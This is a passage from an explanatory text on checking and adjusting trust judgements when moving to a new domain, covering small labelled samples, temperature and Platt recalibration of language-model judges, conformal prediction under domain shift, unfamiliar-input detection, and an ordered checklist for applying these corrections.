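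Fifty cases are even less informative about calibration. If the trustor sorts them into five groups of ten by stated probability, a group with 80% successes has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Fifty cases also give only weak evidence about which of two judgements is more accurate. If the two disagree on ten cases and one is right on eight of those, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time even if they were equally accurate.

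Ranking also needs larger samples. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) tested hallucination detectors on held-out sources with 138 to 166 cases each, and the typical 95% interval for AUROC was still about ±0.09. Small labelled samples are therefore better for catching large failures and fitting one or two numbers than for certifying that a judgement is good.

### Recalibrating on a small sample

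When a judgement still ranks cases well but its probabilities are wrong, the trustor can adjust the probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant *T*. With *T* = 2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75, because the odds fall from 9 to √9 = 3. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the logarithm, which multiplies all the odds by the same factor. The base-rate correction is a special case that changes only the added constant and leaves *T* at 1.

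Temperature scaling has one fewer number to fit than Platt scaling, but it can never move a probability across 0.5, which matters for a model that is nearly always confident and often wrong. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), Gemma3-1B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.687 on one set of questions. Temperature scaling lowered it to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030.

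Those corrections were for a single task. The most detailed evidence about new domains comes from Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. In eight domains, including mathematics, reading comprehension and programming, they asked eight small language models to state the probability that another model's answers were correct. This gave 448 combinations of a judge, an old domain and a new domain. The table shows how each correction changed the judges' average Brier score in the new domain, and how often it made the score worse.

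| Correction | Change in Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, fitted on one old domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt, fitted on one old domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature, fitted on seven old domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt with importance weighting | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt with base-rate correction, no new labels | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature, fitted on 16 new-domain labels | −0.171 | 9% |
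| Platt, fitted on 16 new-domain labels | −0.136 | 12% |

Using sixteen labels from the new domain gave the best result, but it was only slightly better than temperature scaling fitted on old domains, and their intervals overlap widely. Choosing a simple correction mattered at least as much as having the labels. Platt scaling's extra constant carried the old domain's accuracy into the new one.

Importance weighting failed because it relies on overlap between the old and new texts, and there was almost none. A classifier could usually tell them apart perfectly. In artificial tests where the method's assumptions held, weighting reduced the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256. The base-rate correction also worked when only the base rate had changed. When only the meaning of the scores had changed, every correction left the Brier score at about 0.31.

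The best method lowered the judges' average Brier score from 0.414 to about 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would get by answering 0.5 every time. Recalibration had mostly removed false confidence from judges that could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.611.

Stronger judges had less overconfidence to correct. For four models with seven to nine billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on an old domain worsened the score by 0.018 on average, while fitting it on 16 new labels improved the score by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern, losing 0.052 with the old-domain fit and gaining 0.052 with the new labels. The study used only 40 questions per domain, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single transfer.

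Afrin and Shihab also tested whether a drop in accuracy between domains could indicate that calibration had failed. The drop was only weakly related to the results of recalibration, and the relation nearly vanished when they changed the model whose answers the judges scored. With 1,024 labels per domain, a formal test based on the drop detected only 13% of serious calibration failures. Recalibrating with a few labels was more useful.

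Recalibration can make probabilities more accurate without improving decisions, because it can move scores across a fixed cutoff. When the judges accepted answers scored at 0.5 or higher, Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut the share they accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the average loss from their decisions from 0.507 to 0.728.

Recalibration cannot repair ranking either, since it normally keeps cases in the same order. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) found that when classifiers of mental-health posts were moved to Reddit and Twitter, retraining on labelled posts from the new platform restored much more of their ability to tell categories apart than recalibration did.

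### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose a user wants 90% coverage on multiple-choice questions and has 99 questions with known answers:

1. For each question, subtract the probability the model gave to the correct answer from 1. A high score means that the truth surprised the model.
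2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th from the bottom. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new question, keep every answer whose score would be 0.85 or lower, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the new question comes from the same distribution as the old ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to theirs. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. This holds however badly calibrated the model is. The user might then rely on a set with one answer and investigate a set with several. But the 90% is an average over all questions, so sets with one answer can be wrong more than 10% of the time.

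The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the order of the old and new cases carries no information. A change of domain breaks this assumption. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) aimed for 90% coverage with five models that predict kidney disease. Coverage was 80% to 98% on test cases from the original dataset and 21% to 25% on patients from another dataset. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that conformal filtering of a language model's claims also became unreliable when the calibration claims came from a different model.

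Weighted conformal prediction gives the old cases importance weights, so its guarantee assumes a covariate shift. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, adapted the method by comparing questions through numerical summaries of their meaning. They tested 16 language models on all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on the other. For several models, ordinary conformal prediction missed the 90% coverage target in more than half of the pairs. The adapted method raised median coverage for every model, mostly where the ordinary method had fallen short, but needed somewhat larger prediction sets.

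Larger sets contain the right answer more often without improving the model, and a set of all six options would always contain it. The method also needs unlabelled questions from the new domain. With labelled questions, the user can recompute the cutoff and restore the ordinary guarantee, at least while the domain stays the same.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs warns the trustor when a case looks unlike the training data. One simple version measures the distance from each new case to its nearest training cases, and raises an alarm if that distance is greater than it was for 95% of the training cases. If the assistant was trained only on accounts up to ten years old, such a detector could flag a thirty-year-old account.

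A trust judgement can be right despite an alarm, because an unfamiliar detail such as a new logo design may be irrelevant. It can also be wrong when no alarm is raised. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can have nearly identical features inside a model, so distance between features is an unreliable sign even of unfamiliarity.

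A change in what the cues mean is harder to detect, because the detector uses only the cues, and their mix can stay the same when their meaning changes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this in tests where only the relation between cues and outcomes changed. All of its label-free measures showed exactly zero change.

A more sophisticated detector that predicts its own errors has the same limit. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves that when only the meanings of cues change, no combination of a fixed error predictor's scores can detect the change better than chance. Monitoring without outcomes can still detect a shift in meaning that also alters the mix of cues, but the trustor would need outcomes to know whether the meanings had changed as well as the mix.

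### The order in which to apply them

The order matters because each correction relies on an assumption that an earlier check can test. The 50 labels below are a practical minimum for finding large failures.

1. **Hold out whole domains.** If the judgement does not beat a constant guess in the held-out domains, there is little reason to reuse it.
2. **Look for unfamiliar inputs in the new domain.** Where the old data contains nothing similar, treat the trustee as unknown instead of extending the judgement.
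3. **Label about 50 random cases.** Include cases that the old judgement would reject.
4. **Check the ranking.** If AUROC is near or below 0.5, a cue has probably changed its meaning, and the trustor should relearn the judgement. With 25 trustworthy and 25 untrustworthy cases, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of about 0.12, so only a large loss will be clear.
5. **Recalibrate if the ranking has survived.** Start with temperature scaling, and add Platt scaling's second constant if probabilities are on the wrong side of 0.5 and there are enough labels to fit it. Use a base-rate correction only if the labelled cases support it.
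6. **Combine old and new evidence.** Use a discount, or partial pooling if there are records from several domains, and let new results count for more as they accumulate.
7. **Repeat the three comparisons on labels not used for fitting.** If labels are too scarce to set some aside, divide them into parts and test each part with a judgement fitted on the others. Set any cutoff or conformal threshold after recalibration, using cases from the new domain.
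8. **Keep checking a random sample of outcomes after reuse begins.** Trustees may start to imitate a cue only once someone rewards it.
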